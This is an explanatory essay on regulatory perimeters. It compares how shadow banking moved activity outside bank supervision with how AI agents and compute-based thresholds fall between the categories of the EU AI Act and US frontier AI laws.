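# How new AI capabilities fall outside existing oversight, and what shadow banking shows about it

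## What is a regulatory perimeter, and why does activity end up outside it?

A regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms, products and activities that a set of rules covers and those it does not. The term is used mainly in finance. In the UK, firms need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, to carry out financial activities inside the perimeter. Parliament and the government set the perimeter, and the FCA publishes a report on where it works badly. Deciding whether an activity should fall inside is "a finely balanced judgement" (HM Treasury, 2025), because rules that protect consumers also burden firms.

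The perimeter can separate activities that look much alike. In the UK, a £20,000 loan to a sole trader is inside it, but the same loan to a limited company is outside. In March 2026 the FCA said that someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude about a pension is not receiving regulated advice, and cannot turn to the financial ombudsman or the compensation scheme if the answer is bad. A chatbot built specifically to give financial advice is probably inside the perimeter, even though it might give an identical answer.

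Any rule can be split into a trigger, which brings someone within the rule, a duty, which is what that person must then do, and a supervisor, which is the body that checks. A firm can be inside the perimeter for one duty and outside it for the rest. For example, certain UK lenders and money brokers whose work lies outside the FCA's main remit must still register with it under the Money Laundering Regulations. The FCA can examine their anti-money-laundering controls, but its conduct rules and consumer protections do not apply to them.

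A trigger can also leave out a new technology while the supervisor and the supervised firm stay the same. On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks banks run when they rely on quantitative models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, in OCC (2026), defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is also generally for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and applies to smaller ones only if they have significant exposure to model risk. The agencies excluded AI deliberately and, the law firm Davis Polk reported, promised to ask for information on banks' use of it "in the near future".

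### The boundary problem

Charles Goodhart, an economist who had spent seventeen years at the Bank of England, gave the standard account of why activity ends up outside the regulatory perimeter. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that when regulation "actually bites", it is likely to penalise firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it, and business then moves out. He and four co-authors explained the mechanism at length in an appendix to *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009).

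A rule that constrains a bank usually lowers its profits and its return on capital. Close substitutes outside the perimeter then offer better returns, so business shifts to them. Banks also open connected operations outside the perimeter. Before 2007, for example, commercial banks set up conduits and structured investment vehicles, separate legal entities that held assets off the banks' balance sheets. When the boom ends, lenders move their money from the unprotected firms outside the perimeter to the protected ones inside it. The firms outside then have to sell assets at fire-sale prices, which deepens the crisis. Part of the risk may also return to the bank if it believes its reputation would not survive the failure of an associate carrying its name.

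Brunnermeier and colleagues test the argument on "narrow banking", an old proposal to confine deposit insurance to banks that hold only safe, liquid assets. Such banks earn less, so they pay depositors less. In good times, the broader banks outside the boundary would grow faster and provide most of the credit. In a panic, depositors would rush to move their money back to the narrow banks. Brunnermeier and colleagues also doubt that the boundary could be abolished, because they think voters would not tolerate the results of regulating no bank at all and total control does not fit a market economy. Regulators therefore always work between these extremes and have a boundary to maintain.

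They infer from this that a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms are not trying to get round it. But little avoidance can also mean that the boundary is well placed. Their main remedy is to put the boundary where customers have few substitutes on the other side, and that would also lead to little avoidance.

### The argument as an inequality

The same reasoning applies to a single firm's decision. It leaves the perimeter when

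C > S + P

where C is the yearly cost of compliance, including any profit that the rule forbids; S is the cost of switching, spread over the years, such as restructuring, finding new funding and losing customers; and P is the yearly value of the privileges that the law reserves for insiders. For a bank these privileges are chiefly deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank.

*Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation* (Farhi and Tirole, 2020) models supervision as part of a contract that the government offers each bank. A bank that accepts supervision and a limit on its borrowing receives public insurance. A bank that refuses becomes a shadow bank, which lends and borrows as a bank does but without bank supervision. Banks accept only if the contract leaves them at least as well off as they would be outside it, so the government may have to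 sell the insurance cheaply.

Take three invented lenders, with all figures in millions of pounds a year.

| Lender | C | S | P | S + P | C after a 20% rise | C after a 40% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail bank, funded by household deposits | 40 | 15 | 60 | 75 | 48 | 56 |
| Business lender, funded partly by deposits | 20 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| Property lender, funded mostly by large investors | 10 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

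All three firms start inside the perimeter. If a stricter rule raises compliance costs by 20%, the property lender leaves, because its costs rise to £12 million and it would give up only £11 million by leaving. At 40%, the business lender leaves too. The retail bank has far higher compliance costs than either, but it would stay unless they rose by more than 87.5%. Whether a firm leaves therefore depends on how large its compliance costs are relative to what it would give up. The government could keep the business lender inside after a 40% increase by cutting its insurance premium by £3 million, which would raise S + P to 29, but taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of the stricter rule.

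All of these quantities change over time. S tends to fall as the outside sector grows. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that hedge funds shut off from bank credit could jointly set up an institution to supply it, and that funding will reach outsiders, however strict the dividing line, if they are visibly more profitable for long enough. P is low in a boom, when protection against a bank run seems worth little, and high in a panic, which is why the flow reverses. Rescues lower P, because a firm that expects to be rescued even outside the perimeter gives up less by leaving. In 2008, as Farhi and Tirole note, many money market funds and investment banks gained access to public emergency lending that had been closed to them.

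### The objects that AI rules describe

AI rules use technical objects to define when they apply, and some of these objects contain others. An AI model is a trained network. An AI system is a product built from one or more models, an interface and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with limited human direction. A model becomes an agent largely through scaffolding, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, with scaffolding, browse the web, write software and buy things, without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

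There is no settled official definition of an AI agent. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legislation and guidance from four continents, found that these documents cover systems that pose no special risk as agents but miss the engineering choices that determine how risky an agent is.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the trained model, and the total grows with every use. Developers can estimate training compute before anyone uses the model, which makes it a convenient trigger for legal requirements, and several laws use it.

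EU law also distinguishes the provider, which places a model or system on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. If a software company builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model and sells it to an airline, the model's developer is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the airline is the deployer. The airline may know little about how the model behaves. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators have assumed that the firms they regulate have knowledge and control, but with autonomous AI much of both lies elsewhere in the supply chain.

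### Three ways of being outside

Activity can end up beyond the perimeter by migration, by substitution, or because of an original gap.

In migration, someone the rules do not cover takes up a covered activity. In Britain in the early 1970s, "fringe banks" outside the framework of controls did much of the lending on property. When the property market collapsed in autumn 1973, they collapsed with it. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended the perimeter to all banks. Brunnermeier and colleagues note, however, that the constraints that had pushed the business to the fringe were only partly regulatory. An AI counterpart is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An ability that only a large, covered developer had can then pass to a small one outside the rules. According to the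 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

In substitution, the covered party stays inside the perimeter but changes what it does. Suppose a regulator caps the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. A lender can keep the first mortgage under the cap and add a second loan that the cap does not count, so the household owes as much as before. Brunnermeier and colleagues, who favour such caps, see second mortgages as an obvious way to avoid them and would outlaw their use for that purpose. In AI, a developer facing a rule about training compute can instead use more compute for inference, letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Inference is an imperfect substitute, because models also need extra training to reason well.

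An original gap arises when someone starts a new activity that no existing rule describes, without moving or replacing a regulated one. The FCA first raised cryptoassets as a perimeter issue in June 2019, but the statutory instrument creating seven regulated cryptoasset activities came only in February 2026. AI agents are in a similar position under the EU's AI Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act became law before agents were in wide use. The Act still applies to agents in part, since they are AI systems, but it leaves a narrower gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a deployer links several companies' systems into one agent, the chain as a whole has no provider in the Act's sense.

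### Evasion, avoidance and accident

Activity can end up outside the perimeter whether or not anyone intends it. Deliberate routes include evasion, which is illegal, and avoidance, which is lawful. The FCA complains, for example, of online fraudsters who evade blocks by "phoenixing", or reappearing under new accounts. For these fraudsters, S includes the fine or prison sentence they can expect if caught. Firms practise avoidance when they cluster just below the size at which a rule starts to apply. Regulators may accept this. Brunnermeier and colleagues would give hedge funds an explicit choice between staying small and accepting supervision, because a small fund can fail without wrecking a market. Technical change can move activity outside the perimeter without anyone intending it. People began asking chatbots about their pensions, for instance, because the chatbots were available.

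All of these can leave the same gap. Suppose a model's recorded training compute falls just under a legal threshold. Its developer may have hidden part of the training run, planned the run to stay below the threshold, or found a more efficient method without considering the threshold. The recorded figure is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Concealment calls for enforcement, planning around the threshold calls for a better trigger, and greater efficiency may call for a new rule.

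Governments also leave some gaps deliberately. UK competition authorities recommended in 2018 that the FCA supervise investment consultants, who advise pension funds and other large investors. The FCA still wants this, but in May 2025 the government announced that it no longer intended to legislate.

### Why banking is the comparison

Banking has the longest and best-documented record of this problem. Governments tightened and loosened bank rules at known dates, accounts record where money went, and the crisis of 2007–09 tested what had built up outside the rules. *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the tighter rules after the crisis left a boundary problem of their own. Bank rules also resemble AI rules because both start from a recognised kind of thing, the bank or the model, while the risk can arise from an activity that other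 things can perform. Both also face a border between states with different laws, which *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) treats as a perennial difficulty, alongside the line between regulated and unregulated firms. The likeness is weakest at P, because AI rules offer developers nothing comparable to deposit insurance. A developer stays inside mostly because of what it would lose by switching, which can include customers in the country that made the rule.

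## What does the history of shadow banking show about activity leaving supervision?

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, much bank-like business in the United States left bank supervision in two ways. Savers moved cash from banks to a new kind of firm, the money market fund, because the law capped the interest that banks could pay. Banks remained supervised, but they moved loans and securities into separate legal vehicles and guaranteed them instead of owning them, because the rules required them to hold far less capital against a guarantee than against an asset they owned. By 2007 the two were connected, since money market funds were among the main buyers of the vehicles' debt.

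### Deposit caps and money market funds

In 1933 Congress banned interest on checking accounts and gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the power to cap the rates that banks paid on savings. Supporters of the cap, known as Regulation Q, hoped to stop banks from attracting deposits with high rates that they could afford only by making reckless loans. While market interest rates stayed low, the cap cost savers little and gave banks cheap funding. In the 1970s inflation pushed market rates far above the cap. By 1981 a bank could pay at most 5.25% on an ordinary savings account, while three-month Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government, yielded about 14%.

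Wealthy savers could buy Treasury bills themselves, but the smallest purchase was $10,000. A money market fund sold shares to thousands of small savers, used the money to buy Treasury bills and other short-term debt, and passed on the interest after taking a fee. A saver with $5,000 would have earned about $260 a year at the bank and, at 1981 rates, about $675 in a fund that charged half a per cent. Funds kept the price of a share at $1, and many let customers write checks, so the shares worked much like a bank account.

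Regulation Q applied only to deposits, and the fund's customers instead owned shares in an investment company, which paid them dividends. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US investment markets, supervised the funds under rules unrelated to deposit rates. Savers gave up deposit insurance, but that seemed a small loss when the fund held mostly safe, short-term debt. Fund assets grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to more than $180 billion four years later.

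In 1980 Congress passed a law phasing out the caps over six years, and in 1982 it let banks offer an insured account at market rates. Some of the money returned to banks, and fund assets fell by nearly a fifth in 1983. But the funds survived the end of the caps that had made them popular, and by the end of 2007 they held about $3 trillion, partly because companies, which still could not earn interest on a checking account, had become large customers. Repealing a rule may therefore bring back only some of the business that left because of it.

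In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Reserve Primary Fund, run by the firm that had started the first money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer pay $1 a share. Customers of other money market funds rushed to withdraw, and within days the US Treasury offered to guarantee money market fund shares. Savers who had moved their money out of insured deposits received public protection anyway, and the funds had paid no premiums for it beforehand.

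### Commercial paper that banks had guaranteed

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. The international standard before the crisis was $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary company loans. Capital costs a bank more than deposits, so a bank earns a higher return if it can make the same loans with less capital.

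In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) showed how banks did this before the crisis with off-balance-sheet vehicles called conduits. A conduit held assets such as mortgages and company loans, which typically ran for three to five years. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and it repaid old paper by selling new paper. Like a bank, it borrowed for short periods and lent for longer ones. Investors bought the paper because the conduit's sponsor, the bank that set it up, promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

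The wording of that promise decided how much capital the bank needed. Acharya and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

| Guarantee | When the sponsor must repay investors | US capital charge before 2004 | Share of paper, January 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whatever the state of the conduit's assets | Same as for assets the bank owns | 13% |
| Liquidity | Unless the conduit's assets are in default | None | 61% |
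| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit may first delay repayment, usually by 60 days or less | None | 19% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also issues longer-term debt with no guarantee | None | 7% |

Banks wrote liquidity guarantees so that investors almost never bore the loss if the assets went bad, even though the guarantees nominally left that loss with them. The contracts tied "default" to something that changes slowly, such as a fall in the assets' credit rating below investment grade. The typical paper had only about four weeks to run, so investors could collect their money long before the assets met the definition. The bank therefore carried nearly the same risk as if it had kept the loans.

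Regulators knew about the arrangement. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar vehicles, the body that sets US accounting standards put conduits back on their sponsors' balance sheets by the end of 2003. In July 2004, however, the four federal bank regulators ruled that banks could leave those assets out when calculating risk-based capital. They set the capital charge for a liquidity guarantee at one-tenth of the normal amount. On $1 billion of company loans, a bank would need $80 million of capital if it owned the loans and $8 million if it guaranteed a conduit that owned them. The $72 million it saved could support another $900 million of lending. Commercial paper of this kind doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

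That doubling also coincided with a credit boom, which would have expanded the market under any rule. Acharya and colleagues have better evidence that the capital charge mattered. Among large banks, those with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, but were no more likely to issue paper with guarantees that did not save capital. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the lower charge, sponsored no conduits.

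The market broke down on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Investors refused to renew, and by December the amount outstanding had dropped to $833 billion. Conduits with weaker guarantees had the most trouble selling new paper, which is consistent with investors relying on the sponsors rather than the assets.

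Investors lost very little. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 went into default by the end of 2008, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. The sponsoring banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that conduit assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Some banks' conduits had issued more paper than the banks had regulatory capital. Citigroup's had issued $93 billion against capital of $91 billion, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had issued $69 billion against $31 billion. Over the three days around 9 August, a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity had a share return 1.1 percentage points lower than a bank with no conduits.

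### The size of the sector in 2007

*Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013) puts the gross liabilities of US shadow banking at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional banks. This figure counts some money several times. Suppose a money market fund takes in $100 from savers and buys $100 of a conduit's paper, and the conduit uses the money to buy $100 of mortgage securities. The total rises by $300, although households have borrowed only $100. The figure also includes the liabilities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders. It leaves out firms that the Federal Reserve's statistics did not cover.

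The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, estimated that nonbank financial firms worldwide grew from $26 trillion in 2002 to $62 trillion in 2007, when they were about half the size of the banks (cited in Ramos Muñoz, *Shadow Banking*, 2016). By 2011 the total had passed its 2007 level. These figures are rough measures of scale. They include many firms that did nothing resembling banking, and they don't measure how much credit reached households and businesses.

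A system of this size needed some protection against runs, but it had no deposit insurance or regular access to central bank loans, which the law reserved for regulated banks. Pozsar and colleagues explain that private firms sold it substitutes. Banks provided credit lines that a vehicle could draw on if its investors left, and insurers guaranteed securities against default. These firms charged too little because they assumed that different assets would not all fall in value together. When the assets did fall together, investors began to doubt the guarantors too. The run ended only after governments and central banks replaced the private guarantees with public ones.

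### Who took over mortgage lending after the crisis?

After 2008 the rules for US banks became much stricter, and nonbank lenders took over a large part of the mortgage market. These lenders accept no deposits. Most sell each loan soon after making it and use the proceeds to make another. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, found that nonbank lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Over the same years, some lenders moved the whole application process online. Stricter rules and better technology could therefore both explain why banks lost market share.

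To separate the causes, Buchak and colleagues used four changes that made regulation heavier for some banks than for others:

- higher capital requirements;
- tighter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments for a fee, and which new rules let banks count towards their capital only to a limited extent;
- lawsuits over mortgage lending;
- the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for leniency, whose banks then came under the stricter Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

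Each change affected some counties more than others, depending on which banks did business there. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect = (change in nonbank share in heavily affected counties) − (change in nonbank share in lightly affected counties)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the nonbank share rose from 30% to 52% in heavily affected counties and from 30% to 44% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 22 − 14 = 8 percentage points. The 14-point rise that both groups shared would include the effect of anything that happened everywhere, such as the spread of online applications.

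The method assumes that, without the regulatory change, the share would have risen equally in both groups. That might be false if, for instance, the counties whose banks most needed new capital also had the worst housing crashes, and so a different mix of borrowers. Testing four separate changes makes the result more credible, because a hidden cause would have to correlate with all of them. In all four tests, banks cut back more where their burden had grown more, and nonbanks filled only part of the gap.

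Comparing counties cannot show how much of the national shift came from regulation, because the comparison misses the effect of any rule that hit every county equally. Buchak and colleagues therefore modelled a market with three kinds of lender: banks, ordinary nonbanks, and "fintech" nonbanks that take applications mostly online. The lenders differ in costs, convenience and regulatory burden. The economists fitted the model to each year's interest rates and market shares. Fintech and ordinary nonbanks face the same rules, so differences between them are evidence of technology's effect. In the model, banks had slightly cheaper funding and a better product yet lost customers, which suggests that regulation held them back. By their estimate, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of nonbank growth and technology for roughly 30%.

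Earlier drafts of the same work attributed different shares to regulation. The share was 55% in the March 2017 draft (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues) and 70% in the September draft (Buchak and colleagues).

| Version | Regulation | Technology | Neither | Nonbank share of new mortgages, 2007 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 55% | 35% | 10% | 14% to 38% |
| September 2017 | 70% | 30% | 0% | about 30% to 50%, in loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy |
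| Published, 2018 | 60% | 30% | 10% | nearly doubled |

The data and tests changed along with the result between the two drafts. The figure for fintech's share of nonbank lending in 2015 fell from about a third to about a quarter, and the economists replaced a test based on enforcement actions with one based on servicing rights. The model's estimate of how much growth regulation caused is evidently sensitive to these choices, so "60%" is far less exact than it sounds. In every version, though, regulation explains more than half of the growth and technology about a third. The two causes may also have worked together. If online lenders grew faster because banks were retreating, part of the growth is due to both, and no single split is correct.

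Prices are some independent evidence that the causes are distinct. According to the September draft, ordinary nonbanks charged borrowers less than banks did, as they would if they were passing on savings from lighter regulation. Fintech lenders charged more, by 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points in the published version, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan. Their customers seem to have been paying for convenience.

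Lending shifted to nonbanks most where banks faced the greatest legal risk. By 2015 nonbanks made about 75% of the loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that helps people with low incomes or weak credit buy homes. The federal government had brought a series of costly lawsuits over these loans. In the March draft, Buchak and colleagues checked whether nonbanks simply preferred poorer borrowers, and found only weak signs of this among loans outside the FHA programme.

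### Loans that nonbanks could not take over

Nonbanks gained ground in some parts of the mortgage market but not in others. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of mortgage. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy "conforming" loans, which fall below a legal size limit. They cannot buy "jumbo" loans, which exceed it, so the lender usually has to keep them. From 2008 to 2017, nonbanks' share of the conforming market rose by about 30 percentage points, while banks' share of the jumbo market stayed close to or above 80%.

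The banks' share jumps by 30 percentage points exactly at the limit. Borrowers on either side are much alike, but loans above the limit are harder for a lender to sell. If the cause were wealthier borrowers preferring banks, the share should rise gradually with the size of the loan. Nonbanks lacked the deposits that let a bank hold a mortgage for decades, so few of them could have benefited from a stricter rule on jumbo lending, at least until they found another source of long-term money.

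Banks also sold more of the loans they made. Buchak and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if regulators raised capital requirements to 9%. The mortgages that banks make and keep would fall by 88%, but total bank lending would fall by only 25%, because banks would switch to making loans for sale. Nonbanks would make up much of the rest, and total mortgage lending would fall by 10%. Data on the loans banks keep would therefore greatly overstate the fall in lending, and data on nonbanks would miss most of the adjustment because it would happen within banks.

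These results come from a simulation of a country where mortgages are easy to sell. By the economists' reasoning, the same increase would cut lending much more in the UK, which has no large market in which to sell mortgages. They also estimate that the risk of lawsuits and enforcement drove more business to nonbanks than higher capital requirements did.

### The leveraged-lending guidance

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has heavy debts, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the three main federal bank regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued guidance on such loans. The market's rapid growth, weaker lending standards and influx of unregulated investors reminded them of the mortgage market before the crisis. In the guidance, the regulators explained how they expected banks to assess borrowers, rate each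 loan's risk and handle loans that went wrong. They left banks to use their own definitions of a leveraged loan.

In November 2014 the regulators published answers to frequently asked questions about the guidance. They said it covered nonbank subsidiaries of banking groups, loans that a bank bought from others, and loans that it arranged only to pass on to other lenders. Banks therefore could not use any of these arrangements to carry on as before.

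Kim, Plosser and Santos (2017), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance reduced leveraged lending by banks, mainly large, closely supervised ones, but only after these clarifications. An earlier post by the same economists, Liberty Street Economics' *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), had dated the decline from early 2013, when the guidance first appeared. They based that date on quarterly totals of new loans with interest rates at least 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark, and they called the timing suggestive but not definitive. Their later conclusion deserves more weight. It also fits how guidance works, since guidance is not a statute and changes what a bank does when examiners make clear that they will apply it.

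Nonbanks took up much of the business. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, so the loans may have been no worse. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending. This is the "revolving door" of the paper's title, and it left the economists unsure whether the guidance had made the financial system safer.

A hypothetical example shows why it is unclear whether moving lending out of banks makes the financial system safer. A bank that would once have lent $100 million to a company instead lends $70 million to a private fund. The fund adds $30 million from its own investors and lends the company the full $100 million. If the company fails and the loan loses $20 million of its value, the fund's investors bear the whole loss. If the loan loses $50 million, the bank loses $20 million instead of the $50 million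 it would once have lost. The investors' money gives the bank a cushion, but the bank knows less about the company and depends on a fund that may have made many similar loans that could fail together. Whether the system is safer depends on the size of the cushion and on how many banks have lent to the same funds.

The OCC and the FDIC, two of the three regulators, withdrew the guidance and the 2014 clarifications on 5 December 2025. In their joint statement, OCC (2025), which the Federal Reserve did not join, they called the guidance overly restrictive and said it had caused a significant drop in banks' market share and significant growth in nonbanks' share, "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter". They also said the guidance was too broad and had caught some loans to financially strong companies. Finally, they cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office,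 which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the guidance counted as a rule the agencies should have submitted to Congress, which they never did.

The agencies replaced the guidance with general principles. Each bank now writes its own definition of a leveraged loan and sets its own risk limit. In the principles, the agencies also tell banks to count indirect exposures, which would include loans to funds that make leveraged loans.

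Migration is a reasonable ground for reconsidering a rule, but it does not settle what should replace it. Regulators could also have sought power over the nonbanks or set stricter limits on bank lending to them. The case for withdrawing the guidance is strongest if supervised banks would handle the loans more safely and the business will return to them. The agencies gave no evidence for either in their statement. Kim and colleagues did not find nonbanks laxer, which casts some doubt on whether banks would be safer. The history of money market funds casts doubt on whether the business will return. Nonbank lenders have had more than a decade to attract investors and customers, and they may keep both now that the guidance has been withdrawn.

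### Did firms escape the rules or use them?

Ramos Muñoz argues that financial firms exploited rules and institutions that governments had created for their benefit, rather than fleeing regulation. He also argues that shadow banking involved the largest banks and the central markets and had become the financial system itself, so it was not a separate, parallel system.

He adds that lightly regulated lenders played a part in crises long before 2007, including bill brokers in Victorian London, specialised banks in Germany and Austria in the 1870s, and the trust companies whose failures spread panic through New York in 1907. He accepts Goodhart's cycle, in which public protection leads to rules and money then moves elsewhere to escape them, but thinks that focusing on how firms avoid rules hides the role of public subsidies.

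The conduits are his best example. They grew under a capital rule that four regulators wrote for them in 2004, after two years of public argument about this kind of vehicle. Mortgages also support his account. Nonbank lenders escaped the banks' capital requirements, but they relied heavily on the FHA to insure their loans and on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy them. Buchak and colleagues noted in 2017 that the fintech lenders among them depended almost entirely on explicit or implicit government guarantees. Leveraged lending fits his account less well, because regulators wanted banks to be more careful and the lending went to firms the regulators did not supervise.

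The two explanations call for different remedies. If firms are escaping a burden, regulators can extend the rule to outsiders or make it less costly for insiders. If firms are collecting a subsidy, extending the rule may leave the subsidy in place, and the government would do better to withdraw it or charge for it. The inequality C > S + P can account for both explanations, because P, the value of an insider's privileges, is lower when outsiders can get much the same support. Banks that used conduits kept all their own privileges and used them to back the conduits.

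### Four findings

Four findings from this record can be tested on AI rules.

Business leaves supervision for close substitutes. Nonbanks replaced banks as lenders for mortgages they could sell, but made little headway in mortgages they would have had to keep. To predict a rule's effect, a regulator therefore needs to know what outsiders can already do and what they would have to acquire to do the rest. The substitute can also be within the same firm, as when banks guaranteed assets instead of owning them.

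Business moves when regulators enforce the rules. Banks cut leveraged lending after supervisors spelled out the standards they would apply, and lawsuits seem to have driven more mortgage lending out of banks than capital requirements did. If a rule is in place and no business has moved, some may still move later. The evidence for this is weaker than for the point about substitutes because it comes from only one set of guidance and one group of economists' estimates for mortgages.

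Risk that leaves supervision returns through links to supervised banks. Banks had guaranteed the conduits, and they lent to the nonbanks that took over their leveraged loans. The economist Gustavo Pessoa, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists other links that could carry losses back today, including banks' services to hedge funds and their membership of clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade. Supervisors can also use these links to learn about firms they don't oversee. A regulator with no authority over a fund can still ask a bank how much it has lent to that fund, and on what terms.

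Technology explains part of the move out of supervision, about a third in the one market where economists have tried to measure it. They got that estimate by comparing two groups of firms outside supervision that faced the same rules but used different technology. Without such a comparison, it is easy to attribute too much of the shift to either regulation or technology.

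## What do frontier AI rules cover, and where do agents fall between their categories?

Frontier AI rules are laws that govern developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In late 2026 the main examples are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). All three use training compute to identify the models that matter most. The EU's Act has a second set of rules for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, whatever model they use. An agent can come under both sets of EU rules and still pose a risk that no company has a clear duty to manage, because each duty is tied to a model, a stated purpose or a company's role, while much of an agent's risk comes from the tools and permissions someone gives it.

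### EU rules on models

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The European Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether their models are covered. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

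Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and can spread through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the amendments, set out in the Future of Life Institute's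 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the threshold or these duties.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 model providers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused.

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, works through scenarios and estimates the possible harm. Next, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for errors in the tests and for later gains in capability. If the risk is too high, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.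 It sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code covers agents mainly in its testing requirements. Providers must test what a model can do as part of a larger system with tools or scaffolding, so testing single chat answers isn't enough. The Code also lists measures that could make agents safer, such as ways to identify an agent or monitor incidents, but providers don't have to adopt any of them.

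A company that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider too. If T is the compute used to train the original model and M is the compute used to modify it, the Commission's test is

M > T / 3

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, calls this an "indicative criterion". It applies only to companies other than the original developer, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The Commission's spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

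The threshold is very high. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Fine-tuning takes roughly as much compute per token as the original training, so another company would need to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion tokens to use a third of the original compute. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would total only 15 million tokens, or one-millionth of the original compute. A company that adds only scaffolding has an M of zero, because scaffolding involves no training. The test therefore leaves out nearly every company that turns a model into an agent, even though training compute is only a rough measure of what the resulting agent can do.

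### EU rules on uses

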